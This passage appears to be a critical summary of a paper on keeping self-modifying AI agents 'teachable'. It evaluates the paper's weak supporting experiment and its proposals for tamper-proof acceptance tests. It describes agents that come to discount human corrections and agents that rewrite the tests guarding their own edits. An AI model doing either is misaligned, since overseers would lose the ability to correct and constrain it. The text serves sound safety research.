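An agent can also become harder to correct without its reward falling, because it still performs well. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* warns of this harm. The paper calls a self-modifying agent "teachable" if, after any permitted series of edits, it can still take in corrective feedback, new constraints and new goals. An agent could lose this ability by giving less weight to human corrections while it continues to learn from task rewards.

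The paper's experiment only weakly supports this warning. It compares a small classifier whose training stopped at a set limit with one that trained more than twice as far. They reached nearly the same accuracy, 91.7% and 91.5%. A standard correction then raised accuracy on held-out data by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second, but the stated uncertainty of each gain is more than five times the difference between them. Neither classifier modified itself, and they differed only in the amount of training.

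The paper's argument about where to put the acceptance test does not depend on the experiment. If an agent can rewrite the test that its edits must pass, it can remove whatever the test was protecting. The paper suggests keeping the test in hardware, in an external approval system, or somewhere else the agent can't change. Alternatively, the test could apply to changes to itself, but it would then have to tile, meaning that the agent could replace it only with a test that protects teachability equally well.
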